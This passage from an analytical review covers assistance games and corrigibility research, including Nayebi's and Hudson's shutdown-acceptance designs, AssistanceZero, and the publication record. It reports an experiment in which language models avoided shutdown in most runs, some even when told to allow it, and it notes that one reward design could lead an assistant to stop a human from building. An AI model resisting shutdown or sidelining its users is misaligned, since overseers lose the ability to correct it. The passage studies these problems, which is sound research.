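Nayebi calls the ordering lexicographic, but the assistant actually maximises a weighted sum. The weights α₁ to α₅ have to satisfy several conditions, including

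α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

where B is the largest possible task reward. If B is 1 and any irreversible step loses a full point on impact, the weights 12, 8, 6, 4 and 1 satisfy all of them. By acting without approval, the assistant would lose 24 points on deference. It could gain at most 12 on truthfulness, 4 on impact and 2 on the task, so acting would never pay. But if the task reward could range from −5 to 5, the possible gain would be 26 points and the guarantee would fail. This ordering therefore withstands only task rewards up to a known limit.

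In a single round, Nayebi proves, every optimal assistant waits for approval, keeps the switch usable, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and pursues the task only within those limits. If the assistant has learned the components imperfectly, or plans imperfectly, then

P(failure) ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Here ε_ctrl is the utility it loses through poor planning, and ε_model is the largest error in its learned utility. C is smaller when the weights satisfy the conditions by wider margins. With the weights above, C is 5/6, so if ε_ctrl and ε_model are both 0.02, the chance of failure is at most about 8.3%.

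Nayebi's assistant has to ask before every action. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, always asking was the best strategy only if the assistant could tell the user what type of code it had written. Nayebi's assistant can send truthful messages, so how much it loses by always asking depends on how much it can explain.

The guarantee for several rounds is much weaker. Over T rounds with discount γ, the bound on the chance of failure includes the factor

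1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

The theorem also requires each safety margin to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score in a round. With the weights above, the smallest margin is 2 and the largest score is 31, so γ must be below 1/32. No choice of weights can raise this limit above 1/10, because one margin is always smaller than α₄ and the largest score is always more than 4.5 times α₄. The assistant must therefore value a reward in the next round less than a tenth as much as the same reward now. Over ten rounds, the factor is then more than 1.1 billion, so the bound is useful only if the errors are less than about a billionth of the margins.

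The theorem's guarantee of net benefit to people is weaker still. Net benefit, as defined there, requires the average task reward in every safe situation to be at least B. Since B is also the maximum, the reward would have to be perfect every time, and even then the formula allows no error. The theorem therefore gives almost no assurance that the assistant would help, though this does not show that it would do harm.

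Nayebi claims the "first complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game in the workshop version of the paper, but the "first implementable framework" in the longer version. The workshop claim is fair for a single round with no successor systems, if designers can supply the components, but too strong for a machine that operates for a long time. Nayebi also says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

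### Taking away the reason to resist

Hudson converts an existing goal into one that accepts updates, with shutdown counting as one kind of update. The method has four steps:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse updates.
2. Predict the long-term reward each action would earn under the original goal if the agent refused updates.
3. Pay the agent that predicted reward immediately, whether or not it refuses, and give no weight to later rewards.
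4. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

Suppose a task is worth 10 to a robot, and a human will stop it if she can. The robot could disable its off switch at a cost of 1. With a bonus of 0.1, its options are worth:

| Action | Original goal | Converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start the task and refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Start the task and accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch and refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
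| Disable the switch and accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the converted goal, the robot starts the task, accepts updates and lets the human stop it. A tiny bonus is enough because the robot's score no longer falls when it accepts correction. The bonus is the same whether or not an update arrives, so it gives the robot no reason to seek one.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same if updates were certain to leave its goal unchanged. The conversion achieves this for any goal under which preventing updates has no value in itself. Until someone sends an update, the agent also performs as well as one with the original goal, provided its actions have the same effects whatever its goal is.

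This definition concerns the agent's reasons for avoiding updates, so it does not guarantee that updates arrive. A converted robot would still take Carey's detour past the button if the detour gained 0.01 for some unrelated reason, because the prediction in step 2 would be 0.01 higher. Hudson says that designers must ensure the agent loses value by disrupting the channel for updates. They also have to give the agent a working way to refuse correction and rely on the bonus to stop the agent from using it.

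In one grid-world test, agents could disable both legitimate and illegitimate shutdown commands on the way to a goal. Agents with converted goals usually disabled only the illegitimate ones, while agents trained in other ways almost never behaved this way. In another test, picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. A large reward for being updated worked fairly well, but agents trained with it often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for supervised fruit, much like Carey's robots that shut themselves down for a reward of 100. The converted goal came closest to the intended behaviour, though Hudson describes the results as preliminary and has not tested the method on language models.

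### What designers still have to supply

Hudson's method provides only obedience, one of Carey and Everitt's three conditions. The original goal has to ensure the other two, vigilance (people know when to ask for shutdown) and caution (shutting down is safe). Nayebi's single-round benefit result assumes both vigilance and caution, and Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average. With these designs, a machine needs to know less about human values before it will stop, but people still have to recognise when to stop it.

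Benavoli and colleagues argue that a machine still needs uncertainty when it decides whether to leave a choice to someone who makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulations, a machine that kept only its single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. They also want machines to let people say when they cannot compare two options. A person forced to choose between such options may choose differently each time and so look irrational to the machine. Thornley's proposal concerns gaps in the machine's preferences rather than the human's.

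Their title claims more than their argument establishes, because the argument assumes a machine that maximises what it has learned about human preferences. Hudson's agent accepts shutdown without being uncertain about human preferences, and its design uses an ordinary numerical bonus instead of a strict ordering. But the design does not settle what the agent should do while it is running, which is the purpose of the uncertainty in an assistance game.

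Successor systems raise a separate problem. Nayebi's multi-round theorem assumes that every new agent inherits the same five components. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Hudson extends the conversion to successors by letting an agent refuse updates for every agent it creates, and by penalising actions that create agents which would not accept correction. This requires a list of all such actions, and Hudson acknowledges that drawing it up will need further research on the boundaries of agents. The extension therefore also assumes that these boundaries are known, an assumption that Demski and Garrabrant criticised.

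It is also unclear whether ordinary training would produce the required priorities. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who told 13 language models that requesting another maths problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. According to Benavoli and colleagues, most models resisted more often when this instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

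Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply or giving a reason for the shutdown. Thorstad therefore cautions against inferring too much from the original results, and notes that the experiment involved no serious harm. Clearer instructions were enough in these tests, without any of the formal designs. But stopping only kept the models from finishing a few maths problems, so the tests do not show whether instructions would be enough for a model with a strong reason to continue.

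## AssistanceZero and the defence of a research programme

Defenders of assistance games often answer the objections in the previous sections by saying that the games are meant to formulate the alignment problem, not to solve it. This answers some criticisms but leaves open whether anyone can use the framework to build a working assistant.

### A statement of the problem

Hadfield-Menell regards assistance games as a tool for analysing how people choose objectives for AI systems. As he explained on AXRP, AI researchers pick an objective, train a system, check whether it behaves as they wanted, and change the objective if it does not. This works well enough in a laboratory, where a mistake at worst breaks some hardware, but elsewhere the objective often has to be right the first time. An assistance game includes the person who chooses the objective in the model, so researchers can study how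 she might get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell thought this could show which research is worth doing, especially on estimating uncertainty about what people want, but he said it does not provide a recipe for a safe system.

Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), uses assistance games to find failures as well as successes. In one example, a robot pulls levers on the orders of a human who is still learning which lever pays best. The pair can learn as fast as possible if she uses her orders as a code for what she has seen instead of ordering the lever she likes. But if the robot reads the orders with a different code, the pair can do arbitrarily badly. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, describes the agenda as working out what can go wrong when people take part in training,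 and then building tools to help. It lists Joar Skalse among the researchers, although his theorems on misspecification are some of the strongest results against learning values from behaviour.

Shah called assistance games "math poetry about what we want" and coherent extrapolated volition English poetry on the same subject. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's idea that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Neither idea includes a method for building the machine. Vendrov found CIRL useful in conversations with AI researchers because he could discuss one precise mathematical object instead of referring them to clusters of blog posts.

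Russell uses an analogy to square roots to answer the charge that learning values only moves the problem up a level. The analogy also helps show what makes a problem statement useful. The definition "the number whose square is n" is useful even before anyone has an algorithm, because anyone can test a proposed answer by squaring it. An assistance game defines the machine's objective just as exactly, but there is no equivalent test for human values.

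Christiano suggested that critics such as Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo might think CIRL only restates the alignment problem, though he was not sure they held this view. On that view, he argued, CIRL might be a reasonable way to explain alignment to AI researchers without talking about robots that kill people, but people should compare it with other problem statements rather than with proposed solutions.

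The corrigibility conditions of Soares and colleagues describe a machine that people can correct, but not what it should do the rest of the time. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which Dragan co-wrote, instead defines a good assistant as one that helps people quickly reach situations where they have many choices. The assistant does not try to infer anyone's goal. For instance, it writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. This avoids the need for a prior over human values, but a town that wants a wetland may care more about getting one than about keeping other uses of the land open.

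Assistance games do well in this comparison because they specify the machine's purpose and are precise enough that Carey, Neth and Garber could use them to show where deference fails.

The defence that the framework only states a problem does not cover stronger claims about it. Russell's stated aim is "provably beneficial" AI, and *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites his argument that the framework might be the central part of a method for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Anyone who makes that claim has to answer the objections about priors and human models.

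### Whether the framework fits deep learning

The 2022 exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky began with a more practical objection. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* points out that gradient descent, which developers use to train modern systems, has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about human values. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a neural network's many numbers to improve its score. By contrast, when researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to teach a computer to fly a helicopter, they wrote the model of helicopter flight themselves and left the computer to work out a few numbers from a skilled pilot's flying.

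Yudkowsky gave an example of how little programmers can specify. If they could instruct a machine directly, they might tell it to make staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. The machine would look at snow and start making paperclips. He said nobody knows how to give a modern AI even this instruction.

Russell replied that this was true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with hand-programmed parts. He mentioned AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves, as old-fashioned AI does. Yudkowsky accepted that such systems appear to pursue simple goals in artificial environments. But he said nobody knows whether they would still do so if the same training produced general intelligence, including AIs that build other AIs. He also said programmers can specify a goal only in terms of the system's inputs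 or of an environment they fully understand. They could reward a system for making a webcam show paperclips, but they do not know how to give it a goal about the actual paperclips in front of the webcam.

Shah called assistance games a "pretty great framework" but gave a similar reason for not working on them. He would be excited about them if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search. In deep learning, however, the training process searches for a program that scores well, and the intelligent part is the program it finds. For an assistance game to make such a system safe, the learned program itself would have to be unsure what people want and learn it by watching them. Training only constrains the program's behaviour on the training inputs, and of the many programs that would behave the same way on those inputs, only some would reason like a CIRL robot. Shah said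 that anyone who tried to solve this would end up reinventing much of what other alignment researchers already work on.

He also noted that assistance games rely on explicit probabilities over huge sets of possible reward functions, which researchers have no great techniques for handling. He expected advanced AI to arrive before researchers developed such techniques.

### Building houses in Minecraft

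AssistanceZero is the best available test of these objections. Russell, Dragan and their co-authors built an assistance game in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. Only the human can see θ, the blueprint of a house. The human and the assistant build on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each place can hold one of ten types of block, counting air. Both players gain 1 point for each block that either correctly places or removes, and lose 1 for each mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

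If the human's behaviour is fixed, the assistant faces a planning problem with a partly hidden state. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from rewards without planning ahead. It built nothing useful, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned to place hardly any. Adjustments raised the share of the house it built to 7%. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which they warn could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

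AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which needs to know the rules and the score to look ahead. In an assistance game, what happens next depends on the human, and the score depends on the hidden blueprint, so AssistanceZero has to predict both. A single neural network, which remembers the game so far, estimates four things: which actions look promising, how much reward is still to come, which block the blueprint has in each place, and what the human will do next. The assistant uses these estimates to plan:

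1. It chooses an action to try in its imagination, favouring actions that the network recommends or that have done well in the search so far.
2. It samples a human action from the network's prediction and works out what the grid would look like next.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the blueprints it considers possible.
4. It continues from the new position until it reaches one it has not yet considered, adds the network's estimate of the reward still to come, and uses the total to update its opinion of the actions that led there.
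5. After many repetitions, it acts, favouring the actions it tried most often.

The average in the third step is

estimated reward = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) × P(θ | history)

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to stone belonging in an empty place. Placing stone there is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the probability were 0.4, placing stone would be worth −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait and see what the human builds next.

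After each batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its four estimates better match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the true blueprint and the human's actual moves. With the same simulated human that PPO had failed with, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house. The human's building actions fell from 200 to 158, and the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%.

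### Modelling the builders

The assistant had to practise with a simulated human, so the team compared eight. Two chose actions to maximise reward. They predicted real people's moves badly and built much faster than people do. Three others imitated recordings of five people building houses, 18 sessions in all. These predicted individual moves well, but their small errors added up, and the most accurate of them had finished only 71% of a house after 20 minutes, when real people had finished 95%. The remaining three combined imitation with planning, and the one the team chose finished 91% of a house in the same time.

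Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst when paired with the other simulated humans. This supports the critics' concern that an assistant is only as good as its model of the human. It also shows that, for a simple task, a small amount of data can produce a good enough model.

The team then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like commercial ones. One had learned to continue a building as a human would, in the way that an autocomplete tool continues a piece of code. The other was the same assistant after further training to imitate an expert human helper. Each of them worked with the chosen simulated human:

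| Assistant | Share of house finished | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Autocomplete, then imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with the imitation-trained assistant, AssistanceZero and an expert human, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

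Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained that way. They explain that people would find it hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left, without seeing its result. The experiment is therefore good evidence against training a building assistant by imitation, but it does not show that assistance games work better than reinforcement learning from human feedback.

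### How far the experiment answers the objections

AssistanceZero shows that deep learning can train a network to play an assistance game well, which the 2022 post had treated as something nobody knew how to do. Russell's suggestion to combine learning with search turned out to be a good one.

One further result supports Shah, though. When the team switched off the search after training and let the network choose its moves directly, the assistant did just as well, building 27.3% of the house. The human-designed search was needed only for training, and the finished assistant was a learned program. It did well on houses it had never seen, but these came from the same collection as the training houses, so we can't tell from its performance whether it works out what the human wants or has learned behaviour that happens to suit such houses.

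The enormous number of blueprints is also a weaker answer to Shah's point about probabilities than it seems. The network makes a separate prediction for each of the 1,100 places, which takes 11,000 numbers, rather than storing a probability for each blueprint. This is enough to estimate the reward because the reward is a sum over individual blocks. Suppose instead that the human wanted a house entirely of stone or entirely of wood and would hate a mixture. Separate predictions could give each material a probability of one half in every place, but they could not express that the blocks have to match. What people value often depends on how things fit together.

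AssistanceZero still relies on the larger assumptions of CIRL. During training, the network's guesses are corrected against the true blueprint of every practice house. Nobody could supply an equivalent blueprint for human values. Every goal is a house that fits on the grid, so the assistant never meets a player who wants something its designers left out. Each game has one user, who can see the blueprint and never has to work out what she wants.

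The game also has no off switch, and the assistant cannot change the blueprint, so the experiment does not test shutdown or manipulation. When the assistant tears down the rest of a wall, it accepts a correction to its beliefs about the house, which is the easiest kind of correction for an assistance game to handle. An assistant with the wrong idea of what a blueprint is would be a harder case, as the dispute over priors and shutdown showed.

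### Assistance games in 2026

Some newer work makes assistance games easier to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds together. Russell is again a co-author. Their algorithms run in reasonable time and, over many rounds, earn close to 63% or more of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

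Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games that a robot can solve exactly. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. The shape she wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. She puts it at the side. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and that gave her shape a probability of b beforehand, now raises it to at most

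2b/(1 + b)

If b was 0.2, the new probability is 1/3, and the robot builds the wrong shape whatever she does. A robot that expects her to be communicating draws a stronger conclusion. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top to make that clear, so the robot can rule out that shape when she puts the block at the side.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this second robot corrigible because she can direct it to any goal, whatever its initial beliefs. This property is much narrower than the one Soares and colleagues defined, and it still requires her goal to be among the robot's candidate goals.

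The other line of work applies the framework to language models. Laidlaw and colleagues sketched a version in which the user's and assistant's messages would be the moves, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another, which knew the task, would judge the result. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions. It would gain nothing by fooling the user into thinking a job was finished, though it might still gain by fooling the judge.

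In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) build an assistant along these lines without training a new model. Their system, REVOIR, has a language model propose a few things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much better it could act after hearing them, and asks a question only if the improvement is worth the user's time.

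An invented example shows how it decides. A user asks for an omelette, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants ordinary milk in it and a 40% chance that she wants oat milk. The right omelette is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and having to answer a question or send the omelette back subtracts 0.1. If she can't send it back, guessing is worth 0.6 on average and asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant asks. If she can, guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant guesses. REVOIR did ask fewer questions when users could correct it afterwards. That is sensible when mistakes are easy to fix, but the off-switch game was about actions that people need to stop before they happen.

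On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to think.

REVOIR offers a way around Shah's objection, since the reasoning about what the user wants happens in steps that people designed and can read. It can also generate new interpretations during a conversation, which a strict Bayesian with a fixed list of interpretations cannot. But a language model supplies the interpretations, their scores, the imagined answers and the estimates of reward, so the system can still be wrong in ways its designers did not foresee.

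*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) is closer to the sketch by Laidlaw and colleagues because it trains the assistant itself. The assistant, the small model Qwen3-8B, practises with patient and impatient simulated users who have details in mind that they have not mentioned.

All this work replaces β and the other simple formulas for human behaviour with a language model that simulates a person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) identifies such simulated users as a source of the gap between an assistant's performance in training and with real people. REVOIR performed fairly well when its model of the user was inaccurate, but the users in those tests were simulated too, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call trials with real users an important next step.

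## What the publication record shows

Papers on assistance games still appear at the largest conferences, including ICML in 2026, where Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented their learning algorithms. Critics say such papers were accepted because they left out the hard cases. If so, authors should remember cutting hard cases to please reviewers, and papers that kept one should have struggled to find a good venue.

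### What authors and reviewers said at the time

The best-known evidence for this explanation is Hadfield-Menell's remark on AXRP in 2021 that part of the motivation for the CIRL paper was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015". He was answering a narrow question. He had just said that CIRL lets researchers formalise the limits of intentional communication of goals, and Filan, who hadn't found those limits in the paper, asked what they were. Hadfield-Menell agreed that they might not be there, made the remark about peer review, and then said that one of the biggest limits is human cognition.

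He was talking about his reasons for writing the paper. He did not say that he had removed a theorem or an assumption, or that anyone had rejected a draft, and he was not discussing shutdown or wrong priors. The remark still gives critics some support. CIRL assumes that the human can play whatever strategy works best with the robot, and discussing what real people cannot communicate would have shown how generous that assumption is. If he expected reviewers to dislike such a discussion, he had a reason to leave it out before any reviewer asked.

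NIPS accepted the CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016 and has made its four reviews of the paper public. One reviewer called the theoretical results straightforward, and another found them not particularly deep. A third wanted an experiment with real data. The fourth thought that one proof was either wrong or unclear and that another was unsound.

The reviewers also questioned some assumptions. One found it strange that the human and the robot both know the prior over θ. Another pointed out that such games can have several equilibria and asked for a justification of the solution concept, which is relevant to whether the two players can coordinate. The reviewer who distrusted the proofs also doubted that it was realistic to assume expert demonstrations, although the paper argues that a human can do better by teaching in other ways.

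The reviewers don't seem to have been won over by clean mathematics. Simplicity counted against the paper, and the reviewer who found the theory shallow thought its main value depended on how realistic and important the model was. The first reviewer of *Showing versus doing* (2016), a paper on teaching by demonstration at the same conference, noted that its algorithms qualitatively matched human behaviour, a kind of evidence CIRL didn't have.

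None of CIRL's reviewers asked what would happen if the true θ were missing from Θ, or whether a robot in that situation would let people switch it off. As far as the reviews show, leaving out those questions did not hurt the paper. This supports the complaint that reviewers did not insist on the hard cases, which is weaker than the critics' own complaint.

Much as with CIRL, reviewers questioned what a later framework for learning rewards from people was for. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), they first wondered whether it changed anyone's understanding or practical abilities, or was closer to a literature review. After the authors replied, the reviewers decided that it did help people compare existing algorithms.

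### A paper that got in after its author narrowed it

Lawrence Chan, who later studied how machines learn from people with biases, describes a case closer to a controlled comparison in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. In 2017, he and Hadfield-Menell worked on dropping CIRL's assumption that the human knows what she wants. In their version, she could learn whether she liked something only by trying it, as people do with durian. The robot then had to track her beliefs about her own tastes, which is computationally much harder than tracking probabilities over a fixed θ.

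ICML rejected the paper in 2018. The reviewers complained that the framework was general but most of the experiments covered only multi-armed bandits, problems where someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. They asked what the takeaways were and whether any theorems supported them. Many also misunderstood the method and thought the algorithm was choosing the human's behaviour instead of the robot's.

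Chan then limited the paper to bandits, which made it easier to prove theorems. HRI, a smaller conference on human-robot interaction, accepted it for 2019. He writes that the change "got the paper published" but "cut away most of what made the original formalism interesting". In a second post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, he says that much of the paper beyond its main contributions served, if anything, to prove competence so that readers would take those contributions seriously. The main theorem was that a robot that ignores the human's learning can prevent her from ever discovering what she likes.

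This is good evidence that reviewers push authors towards small settings with theorems. It is much weaker evidence that they push authors to drop hard cases, because both versions include the human who doesn't know what she wants. Chan gave up generality. The versions also differed in other ways, as he had left much of the writing of the first to the last two or three days, and he sent the second, with its new theorems, to a different conference.

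The published paper also never mentions CIRL, an omission Chan now regards as an overreaction to the earlier reviewers. He presumably didn't think the connection would impress them. He also recalls that researchers wrote "robot" instead of "AI" partly because some academics in the mid-2010s were "still pretty allergic" to the term "AI". Hadfield-Menell may have had the same distaste in mind when he talked about peer review. If so, reviewers would have objected to the subject of advanced AI, whether or not a paper simplified it.

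### Papers that kept a hard case in

Critics can also point to two early papers on shutdown. *Corrigibility*, which Soares and colleagues presented at an AAAI workshop on AI and ethics in January 2015, allowed for a mistaken goal, and its abstract called the problem "wide-open". *The Off-Switch Game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in the main track of IJCAI in 2017, assumed a well-informed human and offered a reassuring theorem.

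However, MIRI announced only that the workshop had accepted the paper, and mentioned no earlier rejection. Researchers often present work at workshops for reasons other than rejection. Carroll and colleagues gave a talk on changing preferences at an ICLR workshop in 2024, and ICML published the work that same year. A paper that examines several proposals and finds none that meets every requirement may also suit a workshop better, regardless of its assumptions. Workshops also include favourable results. For example, Nayebi (2026) gave a workshop presentation of a guarantee for the requirements of Soares and colleagues.

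The table below includes these papers and others that made or dropped an important assumption. "Favourable" means the result supports the hope that a machine will learn from people, help them or accept correction as its designers intend.

| Year | Paper | Venue | Assumption made or dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Soares and colleagues | AI and Ethics workshop at AAAI | Drops: the programmers gave the machine the right goal | Unfavourable |
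| 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (CIRL) | NIPS | Makes: one human, who knows her own fixed preferences | Favourable |
| 2017 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (off-switch game) | IJCAI, main track | Makes: the human knows what the action is worth | Favourable, less so if she makes mistakes |
| 2017 | Milli and colleagues | IJCAI | Drops: the robot knows which features matter | Mixed |
| 2018 | Carey | AIES | Drops: the robot has the right reward function | Unfavourable |
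| 2019 | Chan's bandit paper | HRI | Drops: the human knows what she wants | Mixed |
| 2023 | Carey and Everitt | UAI | Drops: the machine shares the user's objective | Mixed |
| 2024 | Carroll and colleagues | ICML | Drops: preferences stay fixed | Mostly unfavourable |
| 2025 | Garber and colleagues | AAAI, AI alignment track | Drops: the human knows everything the machine knows | Mostly unfavourable |
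| 2025 | Emmons and colleagues | ICML | Drops: both players see the whole situation | Mixed |
| 2026 | Nayebi | Machine Ethics workshop at AAAI | Drops: deference has to come from uncertainty about values | Favourable for a single round |
| 2026 | Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | ICML | Makes: a shared reward and an informed human | Favourable |

Seven of these papers dropped an assumption and still appeared at a conference, though none has a plainly favourable result. Authors therefore did not have to leave out the hard cases to get published. The list could also include *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), which models a human with limited rationality and was published by a symposium on imprecise probabilities.

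Some of these acceptances are weaker evidence than others. AIES (a conference on AI, ethics and society) and HRI are specialised venues. AAAI published the paper by Garber and colleagues in a track devoted to alignment, where reviewers presumably expect such problems. The two ICML papers are harder to discount in this way, but they date from 2024 and 2025, when many more researchers took alignment seriously. A critic could still be right about 2015 despite all of these acceptances.

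The paper by Milli and colleagues is the best evidence about the earlier period, because it discusses the hard case and IJCAI accepted it in the same year as the off-switch game paper, which mostly left that case out. The two papers have three authors in common. After their theorem in favour of robots that sometimes disobey, Milli and colleagues write that a robot's models of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be wrong, and that the advantage of disobeying could turn into "rebellion regret". They devote a section to such errors.

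A critic might answer that reviewers tolerated the hard case in that paper because it came with an encouraging theorem. Carey's paper had no such theorem, and it went to AIES. But saying that conferences prefer good news would be a different charge, which could be made about most of science. The later papers by Carroll and Garber also count against that charge, at least for recent years.

Carey was both a critic and a developer of these frameworks. MIRI announced the critique of CIRL as the work of one of its research fellows. Carey then co-wrote the main paper on causal influence diagrams with Everitt and colleagues, as an equal contributor, and later wrote about corrigibility with Everitt. Proponents of assistance games also acknowledged the criticism. When Garber and colleagues introduced their game, they credited Carey, Wängberg and a forum post by Freedman and Gleave with relaxing earlier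 assumptions. They also called the fully informed human a major limitation of the original result, but their paper appeared eight years after that result.

The success critics want to explain is also fairly modest. Chan thinks assistance games never gained much traction because they were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022, developers had settled on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which does not model a human acting alongside the machine or explicitly represent uncertainty about what she wants.

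### Why the record cannot settle the question

A list of published papers does not show how many others were rejected. Suppose researchers submitted 10 papers without a hard case and 50 with one, and conferences accepted 5 of each. The published record would contain equal numbers of both, although the acceptance rates were 50% and 10%. Chan's paper shows how easily a rejection can go unseen. He posted it online only after HRI had accepted it, and the ICML rejection is public because he wrote about it years later.

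Unwritten papers are even harder to count. If Hadfield-Menell left out some of his motivation because he expected reviewers to dislike it, there would be no rejection letter to record that. Freedman and Gleave published their analysis as a forum post, which does not show whether they ever wanted to turn it into a conference paper.

There are also too few papers to isolate the effect of simplification. *Corrigibility* and *The Off-Switch Game* differ not only in their assumptions but also in their results, style, authors' institutions and dates. Any of these differences might explain why the first appeared at a workshop and the second in a main track.

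Review reports on rejected papers would help most, especially those from 2015 to 2018, the years for which the critics' explanation is most plausible. If reviewers rejected papers because a problem seemed too speculative or too messy to formalise, that would support the critics. If they mostly asked for theorems and experiments, as ICML's reviewers did with Chan, the explanation would be the field's ordinary standards.

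Researchers could go further with an experiment. They could prepare pairs of papers on the same model, matched for length, style and difficulty of proof, with a hard case in only one paper of each pair. Half of the pairs would report favourable results and half unfavourable ones. A participating conference would assign the papers to reviewers at random. If the papers with a hard case did worse even when their results were favourable, the critics would be right about the cause. If they did worse only when the results were unfavourable, the preference for good news would be a better explanation.

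Such an experiment would have to be large. If reviewers accepted 25% of the papers without a hard case and 15% of those with one, the experiment would need about 250 papers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table has only 12 papers. As an easier first step, their authors could publish any earlier rejections, along with the reviews.
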